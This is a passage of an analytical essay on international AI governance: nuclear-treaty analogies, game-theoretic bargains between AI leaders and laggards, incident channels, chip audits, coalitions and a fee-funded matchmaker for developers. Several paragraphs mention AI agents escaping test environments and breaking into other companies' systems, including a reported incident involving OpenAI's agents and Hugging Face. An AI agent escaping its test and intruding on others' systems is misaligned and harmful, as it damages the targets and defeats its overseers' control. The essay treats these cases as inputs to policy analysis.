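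One historian whom Stafford and Trager discuss denies that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a trade, because in 1968 the United States had not committed to helping every signatory and was willing to share technology with some states that didn't sign. Stafford and Trager reply that other governments would not have accepted the treaty without the promise of help. The trade became more explicit after India's nuclear explosion in 1974, when most major suppliers began to require membership of non-proliferation agreements before they would help.

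*Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, an article in *Orbis*, notes a lively dispute over whether the IAEA system has done more harm than good. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, concedes that the system failed to stop several countries from getting the bomb, but calls it "one of the last points of stability that we have", according to The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*. Grossi also criticises Iran's leaders for boasting that they had everything needed for a weapon while asking the world to believe they would never build one. A country can get very close to a forbidden technology while calling its work civilian.

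Peaceful and harmful uses are harder to tell apart for AI than for nuclear technology. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and a power station needs much less enrichment than a bomb. But the same AI model could be used to review a hospital's software or to attack it, so a supplier would have to control who uses the model and monitor what they do. If countries get access in exchange for following rules, hosted access works better than open weights because the supplier can cut off a country that breaks them. That also gives the country reason to doubt the supplier's promise of continued access.

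### A leader that shares with its rival

In a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager also use a formal model to ask whether two rivals could strike a similar bargain over AI. In each period, a leader and a laggard decide whether to do research. Discoveries bring ordinary benefits, and any of them might be transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then gains in every later period, and the loser suffers a loss. Research also sometimes causes accidents that harm both.

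Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays constant. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard receives new technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes, and both suffer fewer accidents. If either side breaks the bargain, they go back to racing.

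The bargain may work only if the leader is ahead by neither too few discoveries nor too many. In one numerical example, the loser of the race loses 4 in each period and the winner gains 1.

| Gap | Laggard | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | refuses, because it might still win | accepts |
| 2 | accepts | accepts |
| 3 or more | accepts | refuses, because it will probably win anyway |

When Stafford and Trager lower the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the bargain fails whatever the gap between leader and laggard. The laggard would gladly accept, but the leader no longer fears the race enough to share anything. Higher stakes can therefore make cooperation easier by making the leader willing to share in exchange for certainty.

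A leader could pay the laggard not to race instead of sharing technology, but under some conditions this arrangement would fail where sharing would not. Suppose the leader will stop paying once it is five discoveries ahead, because the laggard could no longer catch up. At a gap of four, the laggard knows the payments are about to end, so it starts racing again while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and stops paying at four, and the same reasoning applies at three. Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to punish the leader for breaking a promise.

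The bargain fits the United States and China badly. Chinese developers already learn from published research and from the answers of American models, so the United States has less to offer in return for restraint. It would also have to make private companies give their discoveries to foreign competitors. China would have to give up the race for good, and the model of the bargain represents the winner's treatment of the loser only as a fixed cost. If chip controls widen the gap between the two countries, China may become more willing to accept a bargain, but the United States will see less need to offer one.

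### Smaller deals between rivals

Rivals can start with exchanges in which each side gives up little. Suppose a report on how a model escaped its test environment lowers the sender's payoff by 0.4, because it reveals something about the sender's methods, and raises the receiver's by 2. In the repeated game, two states that each put a weight of 0.5 on relative gains could sustain such exchanges if they valued next year's payoffs at least 64 per cent as much as this year's. To sustain the exchange of chips and models in the earlier example, they had to value next year's payoffs at least 85 per cent as much.

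During the Cold War, the United States shared basic methods of nuclear safety and security with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963, even though the two came close to war over Cuba in that period. Simple methods are easier to share than complex ones, which often require scientists to work together closely enough to reveal other secrets. States would therefore find it easier to exchange a general description of a failed AI safeguard than to help each other repair a particular model.

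In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the US government announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The next exchange was due by November, but there is no confirmation that it took place. Trump's trip to Asia that month was an opportunity for it, but a meeting between leaders would not by itself show that officials had exchanged anything about AI.

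A channel of this kind helps governments avoid misreading each other's motives. Suppose American AI agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. China's leaders think there is an 80 per cent chance that it was an accident. If the United States phones to say it was, that estimate doesn't change, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. But suppose the United States also hands over records of the test. If every innocent government could produce convincing records and only one guilty government in ten could fake them, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls from 20 per cent to about 2 per cent.

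The channel would fail if either side used it to deceive the other, or if officials feared that the other side would use their reports against them. A real incident that the two governments settled without retaliation would be better evidence of success than any number of meetings.

Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress on AI governance only after a crisis makes inaction unacceptable. They want governments to prepare draft treaties, agreed limits and direct lines between officials in advance. Their precedents include the safety rules adopted after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster and the banking rules adopted after the 2007–08 financial crisis. They also describe the disjointed response to COVID-19, which shows that a crisis can divide governments as well as unite them. If one rival blamed the other for a crisis, any existing sharing between them could end.

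### What outsiders can verify

Larger bargains need some way to detect cheating. Belfield proposes first giving each advanced chip a unique identity and recording its owner, then tracking sales and conducting random audits, and later building checks into the chips themselves. Inspectors could then count chips without seeing model weights, which Wilkinson and colleagues say China cannot let outsiders examine.

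Random audits can work well when the register is complete. Suppose a company has 100,000 registered chips and has secretly moved 1,000 of them. An inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. But an audit can't find chips that were never registered, such as smuggled ones or those a government makes for itself. Counting chips also doesn't show what they are being used for. Belfield mentions a proposal to send coded challenges to random chips, since a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with a secret training run. Governments would need to trust this method before basing an agreement on it.

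Stafford and Trager find that a bargain can sometimes survive without good verification. If transformative AI is many discoveries away, or accidents are frequent and costly, a lagging state gains so little from secret research that it prefers to keep receiving technology. A leading state that could hide its discoveries might instead promise to share a discovery on a fixed schedule. Neither solution helps much if both governments expect the race to end within a few years, because secret research then has a better chance of winning it.

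Verification can also make a race riskier if it shows two rivals that they are close to each other, as the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues implies. An agreement could reduce this danger by having inspectors report only whether each side had broken a limit, not how close it came to the limit.

### Bargaining together

Dependent states have less to withhold than China, but they can combine what they have. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that these states negotiate in coalitions, and point to assets on which American developers depend, such as Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories. Both writers want deals for American chips, cloud services and models to include enforceable guarantees of continued access.

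In the earlier model, the supplier would save 3 by refusing an ally access when the chance of a leak is 10 per cent. Suppose ten allies agree that if the supplier cuts off one of them, the other nine will buy less. If the supplier loses 0.5 for each of the nine, its total loss is 4.5, which is more than the 3 it would save, so it does better to leave the ally connected.

The threat works only if the nine would carry it out. If each of them loses 1.5 by buying less, each would prefer to let the others defend the victim. The pact can still hold if one member's refusal to help ends it for everyone. If the supplier would then cut off one ally a year at random, and access is worth 6, each member would lose 0.6 a year on average. A government that values next year's payoffs at more than about 71 per cent of this year's would rather lose 1.5 now than let the pact end.

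A supplier can break the coalition by offering private exemptions. A government that might get one, as Britain reportedly hoped to in June, has less reason to spend money defending Portugal. The members could promise to refuse separate deals, but each would be tempted to accept one during a crisis.

Pooling computing power raises a similar difficulty, because a shared reserve is a cheap defence if the supplier cuts off a few countries at a time but a poor one in a general shutdown. Suppose each of ten countries would need 10 units of computing power after losing its foreign models. If the supplier never cuts off more than two at a time, a reserve of 20 units protects all ten, and each pays for only 2. In a shutdown like June's, which hit every country at once, the same reserve would meet only a fifth of the need.

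Belfield suggests a more ambitious kind of pooling, in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. The allies would join a project they couldn't afford separately, and the United States would gain their money and support. Belfield thinks the project could begin with a pilot and absorb rival projects later. It would protect allies better if several of them held working copies of the finished models. If the United States kept all the copies and most of the chips, it could exclude a partner almost as easily as a customer.

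### A matchmaker for developers

Kapelko proposes an arrangement that relies on developers instead of governments. A matchmaker would pair companies that could benefit from sharing computing power, data or research, charge them a fee, and spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. The fee is "Pigouvian", after the economist Arthur Pigou, because it makes the companies pay for a harm they would otherwise impose on others, in this case the extra risk of disaster when their cooperation speeds up the AI race.

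The mechanism targets what Kapelko, following Tan, calls the Suicide Region, where developers deploy a system even though they expect to lose by doing so. Suppose a project is worth 4 if it succeeds and has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. The leader gets three-quarters of the value and the follower a quarter. Each loses 10 if there is a disaster, and the leader gives up 1 to deploy, whatever the outcome. The leader expects to lose 0.6 and the follower 1.2, so each would rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if neither deployed.

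With these payoffs, companies race in this way whenever the project is worth between 2.5 and 5. Better alignment research raises the chance of safety, and this dangerous range disappears once that chance reaches 95 per cent. In Kapelko's model, the fees eventually fund enough research to reach that level, but the companies may deploy something dangerous first.

Participation is voluntary. Suppose two companies would gain 10 between them by sharing, but finding a suitable exchange, writing the contract and checking each other would cost them 12, so they don't cooperate. If the matchmaker does this work for a total fee of 4, each company gains 3. They might try to leave the matchmaker out of their next deal, but with so few frontier developers it would probably notice, and it could exclude them from later deals.

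The fee has to match the added danger, which nobody can measure well. The research must also improve safety without making AI much more capable. Kapelko shows that if too much of the research advances capabilities, arranging more deals won't make the mechanism work.

Kapelko expects national AI programmes to stay outside the matchmaker's arrangement. Because of export controls, limits on foreign investment and security reviews, an American and a Chinese programme would need several layers of approval to share research, and would almost certainly be refused. They have already given up the gains from cooperation, so the matchmaker has nothing to offer them in return for a fee. The arrangement could still work between companies whose governments allow them to cooperate, but a government could draw them away, for example by shielding them from lawsuits if they joined a federal programme instead.
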